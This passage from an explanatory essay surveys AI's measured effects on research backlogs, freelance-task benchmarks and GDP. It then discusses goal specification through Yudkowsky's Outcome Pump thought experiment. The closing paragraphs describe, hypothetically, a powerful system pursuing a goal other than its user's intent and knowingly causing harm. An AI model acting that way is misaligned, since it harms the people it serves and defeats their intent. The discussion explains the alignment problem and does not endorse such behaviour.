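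A survey suggests that untested ideas are piling up more widely. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The weak-link model predicts a growing backlog if AI speeds up producing ideas more than it speeds up testing them. But scientists with a longer backlog may still be running more tests than before, and better ones if they can choose from a longer list.

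In paid work, AI has improved faster than a strict division between narrow and broad capabilities would suggest. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 thirteen months later. These projects are much more varied than optimising an algorithm, but they need no physical work, and somebody has already decided what the client wants. The best agent still falls short on more than half of them, so a client who can't tell which ones has to check them all.

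Little of this has reached the economic statistics. Jason Furman, an economist who once advised President Obama, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom. Those gains come from spending on AI, not from using it. He calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

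These figures favour the economists so far, although they mostly describe the effects of models much weaker than Fable 5.2. GDP also leaves out much of what users gain, because many people value chatbots at far more than they pay for them. But *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes that most evidence of cost savings comes from tasks that are relatively easy for AI, so harder tasks may bring smaller savings. If the economists are right, the score on the Remote Labor Index could keep climbing for years while GDP growth rose only slightly. If output grew strongly before machines did most physical work, that would be evidence that the economists had set s too low.

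### Getting what you asked for

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually safe wish because experts had already written an exact statement of it in Lean's shared library of mathematics. After Alpöge released his proof, volunteers used two independent programs to confirm that it proved this statement and not a similar one. Most wishes have no exact statement to compare the result with, and a powerful system pursues whatever goal it has, which may not be the one its user intended.

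Yudkowsky illustrates the problem in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump. It has no mind, only a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. In his example, you use a wheelchair and your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, so you set the pump to get her as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump has a regret button, but its settings make any future in which you press it extremely unlikely, so a burning beam falls on you before you can reach it.

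You might try again and forbid explosions, but then she falls out of a window and breaks her neck. Each new condition rules out one bad way of getting her out and leaves the others open, including some you would never think of because no human rescuer would consider them. A weak pump would have few ways to go wrong, but a more powerful one could move her further from the building with a nuclear weapon, or throw her out of the solar system. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". If the genie already shared all your values, you wouldn't need to word the wish carefully, or even make one.

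Any of today's language models can tell that you want your mother alive. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky says that citing this as an objection misreads his essay. He never meant that a superintelligent machine would find human values hard to understand or predict, and the pump isn't an AI. His point was that a full description of what people value would be very long. That length matters for giving an AI the right goal, not for what the AI could know. A system could predict exactly how you would feel about the explosion and cause it anyway, if its training had given it some other goal. The example doesn't show how often training does that, which people can find out only by studying real systems.
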